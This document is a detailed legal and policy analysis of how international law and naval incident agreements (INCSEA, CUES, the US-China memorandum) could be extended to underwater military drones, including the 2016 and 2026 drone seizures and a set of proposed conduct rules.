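|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Ship status, naval marks, an officer and a crew | Yes | Yes, on the surface |
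| Other government ship | Ship status and non-commercial government use | Yes | Yes, on the surface |
| Equipment of a mother ship | A continuing operational link | Shares the ship's | Shares the ship's, while the link lasts |
| State property only | Ownership and military use | Probably, once others can tell whose it is | Doubtful |

Immunity is therefore easier to establish than a right of passage. Lee adds that, in practice, other states can respect immunity only if they can reasonably find out that it applies. An unmarked black cylinder gives them little evidence of its status.

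### Submerged in the territorial sea

UNCLOS gives the right of innocent passage to ships. Article 20 requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea. An underwater drone is an underwater vehicle, so this duty covers it. But a drone that is not legally a ship might have no right of innocent passage, even if it surfaces and shows its flag.

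Passage stops being innocent if a craft gathers information to the prejudice of the coastal state's security, or if it launches or recovers a military device. These rules let a naval drone do little in foreign waters except cross them. But a ship can avoid the rule on launching by releasing a drone 13 nautical miles from the coast, even if the drone then enters the territorial sea and sends its findings back to the ship.

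If a foreign warship breaks the rules of passage, the coastal state's remedy is to ask it to comply and, if it refuses, to order it to leave. A submerged drone may not receive either message, and its owner may be unable to relay one for hours. This makes force more tempting. But Lee argues that surveillance by a drone falls well short of an armed attack, so the coastal state cannot justify destroying the drone as self-defence.

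An owner may argue that its drone strayed by accident. International law excuses a breach when an event beyond a state's control made compliance materially impossible, but not when the state was negligent or had accepted the risk. China made this kind of argument in 2023 about the balloon that the United States shot down, saying it was a civilian craft that had suffered a technical fault. The argument would be weak for the owner of the drone whose planned route passed 2 miles outside a boundary, with a possible error of more than 8 miles. If the owner knew those figures before launch, it had accepted the risk.

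The rule is more generous in straits used for international navigation, where ships may pass in their normal mode. Most navies take this to mean that submarines can stay submerged. A drone's owner can rely on this rule only if the drone counts as a ship or as part of one. The rule is also disputed at the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian and Omani territorial waters meet. Neither Iran nor the United States is a party to UNCLOS. The United States regards the right of transit as customary law that benefits every state, while Iran has maintained that only parties to the convention have it.

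### Surveillance in the exclusive economic zone

In the exclusive economic zone, states disagree about what a foreign navy may observe. The coastal state has rights over resources and jurisdiction over marine scientific research there, but UNCLOS does not expressly permit or forbid military surveillance.

The United States takes this silence as permission. It holds that surveillance is one of the high-seas freedoms that still apply in the zone, and that a survey for naval purposes needs no consent because it is not scientific research. Chinese officials and legal writers reply that such surveys are research or something very close to it, that the zone is for peaceful uses, and that a coastal state may object to activities that threaten its security. Brazil also wants limits, and declared when it joined UNCLOS that foreign states may not hold military exercises in the zone without the coastal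 state's consent.

Drones make the dispute harder to manage because a single measurement can serve both scientific and military purposes. A record of temperature and salinity helps oceanographers study currents and navies predict how far sound will travel. Its legal category depends on why the operator wants it, which a foreign captain cannot tell by looking at a glider.

McKenzie (2021), in *Autonomous Technology and Dynamic Obligations*, identifies this dependence on intent as one difficulty for autonomous craft. Another is the duty of due regard, which obliges the coastal state and a navy using the zone to take account of each other's rights. A crew can meet this duty by adjusting to circumstances. A survey ship, for example, can hear fishing boats on the radio and move away. McKenzie concludes that a drone needs some equivalent: it must be able to communicate something about its identity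 and mission, and to respond to some degree to the coastal state's economic and environmental interests.

Navies could accept the part about responding more easily than the part about communicating. They can program a drone to avoid fishing gear, wellheads and research moorings without revealing anything. A drone that announced its identity and purpose would be useless for covert surveillance, which the United States considers lawful. One compromise would require a drone to identify itself only when it is on the surface or has already been found. Fletcher and colleagues point out that tribunals judge due regard case by case, and that the judges in a 2014 arbitration over the Bay of Bengal left the parties to choose suitable measures, including by further agreement. States could use a code to set out such measures.

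No court is likely to resolve the wider dispute, because UNCLOS lets states exclude military activities from compulsory settlement. China's own conduct may do more to narrow it. McKenzie notes that China has long carried out military activities in other states' exclusive economic zones, and cites a 2020 report of 12 Chinese underwater drones in the Indian Ocean. As its fleet grows, China has more to gain from the American reading of the law, which permits such activities, even though it rejects that reading in its own zone.

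### The glider that China took in 2016

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, an unarmed US Navy survey ship, was recovering gliders in the South China Sea when a Chinese naval vessel lowered a boat, and the boat's crew took one. The Pentagon placed the incident about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines, though Lee notes that the exact position is disputed. The glider had been measuring depth, currents, temperature and salinity. The Bowditch was within sight and radioed the Chinese ship, but the Chinese crew kept the glider.

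In a statement that Park quotes, the Pentagon called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States", accused China of seizing it unlawfully and demanded its immediate return. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device, picked it up to protect passing ships, and only then established that it was American. Chinese officials also complained about regular US surveillance near their coast, but did not say whether they accepted that the glider was immune. China returned the glider on 20 December, five days after taking it.

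China's explanation is hard to accept in full because the owner was in view and asking for its property back. Lee takes China's refusal to answer as a sign that it deliberately disregarded the glider's immunity. The location also weakens China's case. If the Pentagon reported it correctly, the coastal state was the Philippines, so even a broad reading of a coastal state's powers gave China no clear grounds for the seizure.

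The American statement also had a weakness in its use of the word "vessel", since a glider a couple of metres long is hard to describe as a vessel in the ordinary sense. The handbook's later phrase, "sovereign property", is easier to defend.

The incident is still the best precedent for a rule on returning seized drones, since China gave the drone back while the two governments continued to disagree about the law. It also led a maritime law expert at a Chinese government think tank, Yan Yan, to propose covering underwater drones in an appendix to CUES, the voluntary naval code of 2014. Huang's *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes* reported the proposal that month and quoted Yan's description of the drones as a legal grey area.

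### The drone that Iran took in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced they had "trapped" a modern American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Guards released a picture, and Iranian state media identified the vessel as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre drone that Anduril builds for about $2.5 million. Iran also claimed to have taken a smaller drone, a REMUS 600.

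A Pentagon spokesperson said that an underwater drone had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying the area in support of operations (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). The spokesperson described it as an older model that carried no classified sonar and had collected no sensitive data, but did not name the type or address Iran's claim to have captured it.

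Both accounts of the Dive-LD could be mostly true. A failed drone might have floated to the surface and drifted until an Iranian boat reached it, and the Guards could then have presented the recovery as a trap. The picture is fair evidence that Iran has an American drone, but it does not show how Iran got it. Reuters could not verify the claim.

Different law applied than in 2016 because the United States and Iran were at war. American forces had launched new strikes around the strait a week earlier. Immunity protects a state's property from other states in peacetime, but it does not protect military equipment from an enemy. In an armed conflict between states, a military drone is a lawful target, and if the enemy captures it, it becomes booty of war and changes ownership without any court proceedings. Iran therefore had no duty to return the Dive-LD. Unlike in the 2016 statement, the Pentagon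 did not ask for the drone back in the remarks Ali and Brock report.

Even in war, a state may not capture enemy property in neutral waters, and part of the strait is Omani territorial sea. If Iran took the drone there, it infringed Oman's neutrality. A lull in the fighting would cause more trouble for a code, because the drone's owner could argue that peacetime rules applied again while the state holding it argued that the war was still going on.

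### A clause on status, recovery and return

The drafters of a code do not have to decide whether drones are ships. They can attach the protection and the duties directly to the drone, whatever it is, with a clause along these lines:

1. A drone that a state uses for non-commercial government purposes is immune from seizure by other participating states, subject to paragraph 4. This does not affect any state's position on whether the drone is a ship or a warship, or on military activities in the exclusive economic zone.
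2. Each state marks its drones with their nationality and a contact point that answers at all hours. The owner of an unmarked drone must prove ownership before it can claim immunity or return.
3. No state sends a submerged drone into another's territorial sea without consent, except where the law on straits allows it. A drone that detects that it has strayed surfaces, shows its flag or a light, and leaves.
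4. A state may recover another's drone if the drone is disabled, endangers shipping or is in the recovering state's territorial sea without permission. It notifies the owner within 24 hours, or issues a public notice if it cannot identify the owner.
5. The recovering state returns the drone within 14 days of a request and opens it only to make it safe. The owner pays the costs. A request for return is not an admission that the drone broke any rule.
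6. Paragraphs 1, 4 and 5 do not apply between states that are in armed conflict with each other.

The reservation in paragraph 1 would let the United States and China join without giving up their positions on surveillance. China could still protest about American gliders near its coast, but it would have to leave working ones alone and return any it recovered. The deadline in paragraph 5 is not demanding, since China took only five days to return one in 2016.

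The United States would probably welcome the rules on immunity and return, which match its own doctrine. It would like paragraph 3 less, because its lawyers argue that drones flagged as ships already have a right of innocent passage, and they would not want a code to suggest that other drones have none. Any navy that runs covert missions would dislike the marking rule. Under paragraph 2 it could still leave a drone unmarked, but it would then have to choose between losing the drone and admitting it was there. Most navies would probably accept the loss. With a contact point marked on the hull, foreign fishermen or coastguards who found a drone adrift would know whom to contact.

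Coastal states would object most to paragraph 5. A government that catches a foreign drone mapping the approaches to its naval base will want to examine the drone's memory, and paragraph 5 would require it to return that evidence unread. Brazil and other states that want more control over their exclusive economic zones would probably say this protects spies. The drafters could let the coastal state keep a drone found in its territorial sea until the owner explained why it was there, but the owner could simply blame a navigation fault. China might support or oppose the paragraph, depending on whose coast was involved.

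Iran could sign the clause and still keep the Dive-LD, because paragraph 6 follows the existing law of war in making an exception for equipment captured from an enemy. Almost every navy would reject the clause without that exception, because they would have to promise to return such equipment.

The promise not to open a drone would also be nearly impossible to check. A state with a workshop could take the drone apart, photograph it and reassemble it within 14 days. Owners would still have to encrypt or erase their data and assume that the finder had copied whatever it could.

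## How agreements on incidents at sea work for crewed ships

Navies also have agreements meant to stop their ships from colliding with or alarming one another, whereas a clause on seizure applies only after an encounter has gone wrong. People who want a code for drones usually start from these agreements. The main ones are INCSEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972; CUES, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014; and a memorandum that the United States and China signed later that year.

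In *海上信頼醸成措置と国際法*, a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Ishii finds four kinds of duty in agreements on incidents at sea. Ships must refrain from certain acts, take care over matters such as speed and distance, contact each other by agreed methods, and give notice of exercises or share other information. Some of these duties repeat rules that already bind the parties, above all the COLREGs. Others cover behaviour that international law had not regulated.

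### The collision rules underneath

The COLREGs apply to warships as well as merchant ships. They require every vessel to keep a lookout and travel at a safe speed, and they set out which vessel must give way. When the paths of two ships under engine power cross, for example, the one with the other on its right-hand side must keep clear. Lights and sound signals show a vessel's type and which way it is turning.

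Most of the give-way rules apply only when the vessels are in sight of one another. Under Rule 3, reproduced in Portreath Harbour's *General Rules 1-3*, this means that people on one vessel can see the other, so a radar contact is not enough. In fog, a separate rule requires ships to slow down and proceed with caution.

The COLREGs work best when ships are just passing each other. They are less suited to a warship that follows an aircraft carrier for days, as closely as its captain dares. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, notes that the collision rules do not fully account for surveillance and that no recognised rules governed how military aircraft should approach ships, two gaps that INCSEA addressed.

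### INCSEA

During the 1960s, Soviet and American ships bumped each other, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes by the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the talks took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs kept them practical and away from politicians. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

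The negotiators settled on general standards of conduct instead of fixed distances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. A captain can judge what a standard such as "well clear" means in particular sea conditions, but a drone's programmers need a specific distance, so a code for drones could not simply copy the phrase.

Pedrozo (2012) goes through the text article by article in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Commanders must observe the letter and spirit of the collision rules. They must stay well clear of the other side's ships, and keep out of the way of formations and of ships launching aircraft or refuelling. A ship on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.

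The agreement also bans acts that look like the start of an attack. Ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, fire flares towards its ships or shine searchlights on their bridges. A captain who sees a missile launcher swing towards the ship may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot first. The amended agreement also bans the harmful use of lasers and deliberate interference with communications.

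Ships announce their intentions with signals from the COLREGs, the International Code of Signals and a special table that the two navies adopted in 1974. They can send these by flag, lamp or radio. For instance, "RT9 – 6" means that the sender will cross 600 metres behind the other ship, which answers "ZL1" to confirm.

Two signals in the table come close to covering drones. One gives the direction of the sender's "unattached hydrographic survey equipment", which would describe a glider well. The other warns that a submarine will surface within two miles of the sender in the next 30 minutes. Both depend on a nearby ship that knows where the submerged object is. A drone that had drifted 8.6 miles off course, as in the earlier coastal example, could surface well outside the two-mile radius.

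Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This works for a gunnery exercise in a fixed area, but a drone travelling at 5 knots would cover 360 to 600 nautical miles in that time. A rival given notice of its route would know where to look for it.

If a captain believes the other side has broken the agreement, the ship reports it at once. The navy can raise the case with the other side's naval attaché, but under the US instruction, officers are not to treat these conversations as diplomatic protests. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, video. The US instruction describes video as by far the most convincing evidence. The two navies discuss the cases at an annual meeting.

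INCSEA covers submarines only while they are on the surface. Smith reports that the United States insisted on having no rules for encounters between submarines. It probably did so because such rules would have made its own submarines easier to find. The 1972 definitions were also written for craft with people on board, describing a warship as having a crew under naval discipline and an aircraft as "manned".

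Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Norway and Russia have since updated their 1990 agreement to include "ROV's", according to High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea*. The term usually means underwater vehicles steered through a cable. These are the easiest kind to add because an operator is watching and a ship is close by. Still, the update is good evidence that two wary neighbours can extend an old agreement to new craft.

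### CUES

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, where naval chiefs meet every two years, began discussing the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in 2000. *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014) records that China was the only country to reject the code at the 2012 meeting. China had objected to wording in earlier drafts that suggested the code might have legal force.

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium passed a version of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) in April 2014, at a meeting China hosted in Qingdao. According to the U.S. Pacific Fleet, an overwhelming majority of the voting members supported it. The English text, reproduced with a Japanese translation in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), describes the code as voluntary and non-binding, and says it is not an international agreement or treaty. The symposium also declines to arbitrate disputes.

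Much of CUES resembles INCSEA, but in softer language. Under CUES, navies are expected to comply with the COLREGs. Where INCSEA prohibits simulated attacks, CUES lists them among actions that "the prudent commander might generally avoid". Ships that meet unexpectedly call each other on a common radio channel, in English unless they agree otherwise, and identify themselves. They can then choose whether to exchange positions and intentions. CUES has no annual review of incidents, but anyone competent can send suggested changes to the symposium's secretariat.

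CUES counts submarines as naval ships and uncrewed aircraft as naval aircraft. Its definitions do not mention uncrewed surface or underwater craft, and analysts Huang interviewed in 2016 believed it did not cover underwater drones. Singapore has since proposed an underwater version.

The code arguably covers some drones already. It defines a naval auxiliary as a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial government service. That definition does not mention a crew, so a government that calls its drones vessels, as the Pentagon did in 2016, could claim that they qualify. It would gain little in practice, because the code addresses its advice to a commander or master, who should consider, for example, the crew's training and how well they understand the other vessel's intentions when choosing a safe distance.

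### The US-China memorandum

Both governments had resisted a bilateral agreement. China thought such an agreement would imply a hostile relationship like that between the Soviet Union and the United States, according to a press report carried by U.S. Pacific Command. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the U.S. Navy, said in 2011 that the existing rules of the road were enough. Pedrozo, who had helped negotiate an earlier consultation agreement with China, said a Chinese INCSEA would raise the standing of China's navy by treating it as an equal.

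A dangerous Chinese interception of a US P-8 patrol aircraft in August 2014 gave the talks some urgency, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* reports that officials then held five week-long meetings over eight weeks. President Xi had proposed such measures to President Obama in 2013, so China could support the result without seeming to accept an American demand.

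The preamble to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air* (2014), published by the Department of Defense, notes that both states are parties to the COLREGs, that these apply to naval ships, and that both navies helped develop CUES. The original rules covered surface vessels, and a 2015 annex added encounters between aircraft. The parties need to follow the annex only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out, so an officer could excuse almost any departure from it.

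One of the memoranda between the United States and China provides for an annual assessment of incidents, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement*. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends amending the US-China agreements to cover uncrewed systems.

| | INCSEA | CUES | US-China memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
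| Legal force | Treaty | Voluntary | Non-binding |
| Use of the COLREGs | Requires commanders to observe them | Expects navies to comply | Recalls that they apply to both navies |
| Review | Annual meeting of the two navies | Suggestions to a secretariat | Annual assessment |
| Submarines | Only on the surface | Included as naval ships | Outside the rules for surface vessels |
| Uncrewed craft | Outside the 1972 definitions | Aircraft only | CNAS proposes adding them |

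### How well they have worked

The figure usually cited for INCSEA's success is a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes it from an article by a retired American admiral, Eric McVadon, and does not explain how the incidents were counted. Each navy kept its own records and decided for itself what counted as an incident. The figure also doesn't show how often the fleets met, and a count of incidents means little without that. It is plausible that incidents fell, but the exact size of the fall is doubtful.

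The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones assessed the agreement's first decade or so in his 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. According to CNAS, he concluded that it made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them, which is probably the fairest verdict. No serious incident occurred between Soviet and American warships in 1973, when nearly 150 of them gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War.

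Relations between the two governments also improved in the early 1970s, which might explain some of the change. The years after 1979 are a better test because relations were bad. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations in April 1980 around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer replied that the review was where the navy was supposed to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow two weeks later.

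The procedure could also change behaviour. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the annual meeting. The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Later that year Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that the Soviet Union had shot down. The harassment stopped after the United States protested through INCSEA, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

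Most of this testimony is American. Winkler's standard history of the subject uses almost no Russian sources, according to a review from Air University. Soviet officers may have had different complaints, but they kept attending the annual consultations, which the U.S. and Russian navies were still holding in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

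INCSEA's best-known failure came in February 1988, when two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and USS Caron in the Black Sea. A Soviet admiral had warned a month earlier that foreign ships violating Soviet sovereignty should be destroyed, according to National Review (2019). The American ships were inside the Soviet territorial sea, where they claimed a right of innocent passage, and INCSEA applies only outside it. The incident is therefore better evidence of the agreement's limited reach than of poor compliance, although CNAS treats it as a case of a state breaking an agreement that had become inconvenient. A drone that strayed over the same boundary would lose INCSEA's protection when it needed it.

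The two governments partly closed that gap in 1989 with an agreement on dangerous military activities. It covers units that enter the other side's territory unintentionally or in distress. A drone code could include similar provisions, although the agreement was written for units whose commanders can explain their actions.

The record in Asia is more mixed. In 2015 the USS Fort Worth met a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea, and the two ships used CUES without trouble; the US Navy's second-in-command called the code a success, according to U.S. Pacific Command. But a Chinese warship nearly collided with the USS Decatur in 2018, and another passed dangerously close to an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. The captains in these cases had a radio and a shared vocabulary, but the Chinese side objected to the American ships' presence, which better communication could not resolve.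 SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) judged it unclear how well such mechanisms would work as close tracking became more common.

CUES also leaves out coastguards and fishing boats. Pedrozo found that civilian agencies, rather than the navy, carried out most Chinese harassment of US ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. In 2009 two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. Towing away a drone would be much easier, and a code that bound only navies would not prevent a fishing boat from doing it.

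In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, according to the Pentagon, and the drone crashed into the water. CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this, because a state that wants to break one can. Russia also had an excuse, because the 1972 INCSEA agreement defines aircraft as crewed and the MQ-9 had no pilot on board. The case is a poor test of the agreement, but it shows how a state may treat a rival's drone when nobody's life is at stake.

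### What changes when the craft is a submerged drone

INCSEA and CUES work because captains can watch each other. The ban on aiming weapons has some force because the other crew can see a gun turn and film it for the annual review. A crew cannot see a drone open its payload bay at a depth of 50 metres. Most of the COLREGs' give-way rules also do not apply underwater, because neither vessel can see the other. A submarine crew may hear a drone, but sound alone gives them little evidence to show a foreign navy at the annual review.

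The agreements also assume that the two sides can talk immediately. Under CUES, a ship that meets an unidentified vessel calls "unknown station" by radio and adds its position, course and speed. A submerged drone would not receive the call, and its owner might not hear from it for hours. This delay would matter much less for the attaché channel and the annual meeting, because they already deal with incidents days or months afterwards. A drone code could probably copy these parts of INCSEA with the fewest changes.

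Finally, captains avoid collisions partly because people on both ships could die, and as Lee observes, states already use force more readily against uncrewed craft. Having nobody on board arguably makes drones safer for everyone, and CNAS suggests that in a crisis they could serve as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, letting governments show resolve without killing anyone. This argument is persuasive when two drones meet or a warship pushes a drone aside, but much less so when a drone approaches a crewed submarine, because its captain may not be able to tell the drone from a torpedo.

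## Rules for encounters under water and near seabed cables

A submarine captain would have less reason to fear an approaching drone if navies had agreed that drones turn away from submarines. Programmers would need to build that rule into the drones before launch. Singapore's navy came closest to proposing such a rule a decade ago. European governments and the United Nations' shipping agency have since written codes for uncrewed craft, but these address safety rather than encounters between rival navies.

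### Singapore's underwater code

In 2016 Singapore proposed an underwater version of CUES at a submarine safety conference in South Korea, according to *Promoting Safer Submarine Operations* (2016) in Pioneer, the Singapore armed forces' magazine. The Diplomat described the draft as a set of non-binding procedures for preventing collisions, including basic manoeuvres from existing manuals. The Singaporean defence blogger Boey reported in *Republic of Singapore Navy (RSN) proposes code of conduct for underwater encounters* (2016) that it also covered meetings between submarines and underwater drones. The official accounts mention only submarines, so it is uncertain how far the draft covered drones.

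In the most concrete measure Boey describes, a submarine would release a red smoke flare before an emergency surfacing, and ships that saw it would clear the area. In 2001 the USS Greeneville surfaced suddenly beneath a Japanese training ship, the Ehime Maru, and nine people died. Merchant ships have no sonar, so they need a warning they can see. A drone could carry a small flare or a flashing light for the same purpose.

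Some governments worried that they would have to share secrets. At the close of a maritime exercise, Singapore's navy chief assured them that the code was "certainly not waterspace management", which he said would be "a great faux pas" for sensitive submarine operations (Lai, 2017, *Speech by Chief of Navy RADM Lai Chung Han at the Closing*). Leaving out waterspace management made the proposal easier to accept but removed the measure most likely to keep submarines apart. At the same event, Lai launched a website that shows submarine operators the positions of supertankers, mobile oil rigs and other hazards. The site covers almost all collision hazards except other submarines, so navies can use it without revealing anything.

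The underwater code made little progress. *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain* (Koh, 2023) reports that the Western Pacific Naval Symposium approved a revised CUES in 2018 that counts submarines as naval ships. But in 2019 the South China Morning Post's *US and China's underwater rivalry fuels calls for submarine code of conduct* still found no regionally accepted rules for operating submarines. In June 2024 *Navigating Security Dilemmas in Indo-Pacific Waters* (Erästö, Su and Wan, 2024), a report from the Swedish institute SIPRI, still treated the underwater code as an idea for the future. There is no public sign that navies have adopted it since.

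Erästö and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could try such a code first. A trial would show whether the procedures work, but allies already use waterspace management to keep many of their submarines apart. They guard the positions of their missile submarines more closely, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Rules about evasive action would not have helped, and small, quiet drones would also be hard to detect.

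### The European and IMO codes

The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) has a short code of conduct in an annex. Seven EU states began the work behind the guide with the shipbuilder DCNS and the defence company Saab, and two more states joined for this edition. Operators who adopt the code promise that their craft will be at least as safe as a crewed equivalent and that trained people will run them. Before each mission they must consider what could go wrong, including losing the communications link to the craft. Under a checklist, they should also name the person responsible for each stage and set conditions for handing control to the machine.

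The annexed code is based on one for the aerial drone industry, and operators, not states, make its promises. A navy could adopt most of it without consulting any other navy. It would have trouble with the promise to share contingency plans "openly with all appropriate authorities", which is reasonable for a trial in home waters but not for a survey off a rival's coast. The guide is therefore a good source for the command part of a drone code but less useful for rules on encounters.

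The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code applies only to cargo ships and expressly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a human master stays responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore. The master must also be able to intervene when necessary, according to the National Law Review.

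*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on an advance draft, questions whether any function can be fully autonomous if a human must oversee it. The practical obstacle for a submerged drone is the lack of a communications link. A drone code could copy the rule on responsibility, but it could not guarantee that the responsible officer would always be able to intervene.

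The IMO code's most useful idea for drones is the "fallback state", a condition defined in advance that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. The ship must be able to reach this state, stay in it safely and recover from it. Navies have good reason to hide what their drones do after losing contact, but they could still agree, for example, that no drone will wait in a shipping lane or settle on a charted cable. Each navy could choose how to meet that commitment.

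The IMO plans to study how the voluntary code works, adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Moving to binding rules would be much harder for navies than for shipping companies. Navies approve their own drones and publish little about accidents, so they would have less shared experience to base the rules on. Some are also still settling their national rules. In September 2026 a British minister said that work was continuing on how to regulate and classify uncrewed surface vessels (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*).

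### Six rules for daily conduct

Koh ranks confidence-building measures by how hard they are to negotiate. Declarations of principle are the easiest. Measures that make forces more transparent come next, and measures that constrain what forces may do are the hardest. Applied to six possible rules for underwater drones, the ranking looks roughly like this:

| Subject | What the rule could say | Type |
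|---|---|---|
| Identification | A drone answers a standard short-range sound signal with a code for its state | Transparency |
| Separation | In listed straits, drones keep to a published depth band | Constraint |
| Submarines | A drone that detects a crewed submarine nearby turns away and does not follow it | Constraint |
| Lost drones | The owner warns shipping when a drone may be adrift | Transparency |
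| Interference | No state deliberately jams or dazzles the sensors a drone uses to navigate | Constraint |
| Contact point | Each state keeps a desk that answers at all hours | Transparency |

#### Identification

Painted marks and a light can identify a drone on the surface. The European Defence Agency recommends clear marks partly because a passing ship might otherwise take a drone for abandoned property and salvage it. An older convention on ocean-measuring devices covered marks, lights and signals, including those for submersible devices, but never entered into force. A surfaced drone could also broadcast its identity by radio. The IMO is introducing a ship-tracking system, expected to come into use in 2028, that authenticates messages, which makes it harder to send a false identity.

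A submerged drone would need a transponder, a device that replies when it receives a particular signal. A ship can work out its distance from the transponder by timing the reply. A delay of four seconds means that the drone is about 3 kilometres away. The longer the transponder's range, the harder it would be to keep the drone's position secret, because a rival could find drones by sending the signal into an area and waiting for replies.

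Using a high frequency would largely prevent a drone's transponder from giving away its position. By the standard absorption formula, sound at 100 kilohertz keeps only about one part in 2,500 of its power after a kilometre, and spreading weakens it further. Only a vessel close to the drone would get an answer, and that vessel would probably have found the drone already. Submarines would still rarely use the system, because sending the signal would reveal their own position. Navies would also want to switch the transponder off for covert missions. The rule would therefore mainly help surface ships identify drones that were not on such missions.

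#### Separation

Depth bands are simple for a drone to follow but hard to fit into shallow water. Boey gives a typical depth of 60 to 70 metres for the southern South China Sea, where a fully laden supertanker reaches about 20 metres below the surface. If the water is 65 metres deep and submerged craft stay 10 metres below the tanker and 5 metres above the seabed, they have 30 metres to share. A submarine 15 metres tall from its keel to the top of its fin would take up half of this, leaving 15 metres for a drone and the gap between them.

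A permanent depth band would show a rival which depths to search, but not whether a submarine was in the strait on a particular day. Little secrecy would be lost, because water this shallow leaves the rival few depths to search. In the open ocean, submarines and drones choose their depth partly to hide from sonar, so navies would probably refuse a fixed band. Reserving an area for a drone would reveal more than a depth band, because the notice would show where and when its owner planned to operate.

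#### Meeting a submarine

A drone that only listens can tell a submarine's direction fairly well but its distance only roughly. If the sound grows louder while its direction stays the same, the two craft may be on a collision course. The drone could then turn at right angles to the submarine's path. If the submarine was 2 kilometres away and approaching at 10 knots, it would take about six and a half minutes to reach the drone's original position. A drone travelling at 5 knots would have moved a kilometre to the side by then.

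This behaviour would also help the submarine's captain. A torpedo travels several times faster than a drone and normally steers towards its target, so a slow contact that turns away is unlikely to be a torpedo. Erästö and colleagues recommend training commanders to assume an accident or misunderstanding in close encounters, and to consult a superior before concluding otherwise. A submerged captain may be unable to consult anyone without being detected, so predictable behaviour by the drone is more valuable.

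A rule requiring drones to turn away from submarines would reveal what their sonar can detect. A rival could send a submarine towards a drone several times, at different speeds, to find out how good its sonar is. Navies could limit this by requiring the drone to turn only at short range, even if it had detected the submarine much earlier.

Navies would find the ban on following submarines much harder to accept. They want drones for anti-submarine warfare, and finding a submarine is of limited use if the drone must then leave. The United States also refused to include encounters between submerged submarines in INCSEA. Navies might agree on how to avoid collisions if they kept the right to follow at a distance, but such rules would be less reassuring to a captain who knows that a drone is following.

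A drone might also fail to detect a submarine and collide with it. In 2021, an American submarine hit an unidentified object in the South China Sea, injuring 11 sailors, and a Chinese state broadcaster warned that such operations risked a war through miscalculation. If the object had been a Chinese drone, tensions would have been harder to calm, even if neither side had intended the collision.

#### Lost drones

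Maritime authorities already broadcast warnings about drifting hazards, and the European Defence Agency lists such warnings among the notices an operator may need to arrange before a mission. A notice about a lost drone could give its size and colour, its last known position, any danger from its batteries or payload, and a telephone number. It would not need to include the mission or planned route.

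Timing is more difficult, because a missed report does not prove that the drone is lost. Suppose its owner waits for two missed reports, 12 hours apart. At 5 knots, the drone could by then be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its last reported position, an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles. A warning for an area that large would be of little use to ships. A better rule would require an emergency beacon with its own battery that transmitted the drone's position once it surfaced. The owner could then issue a precise warning.

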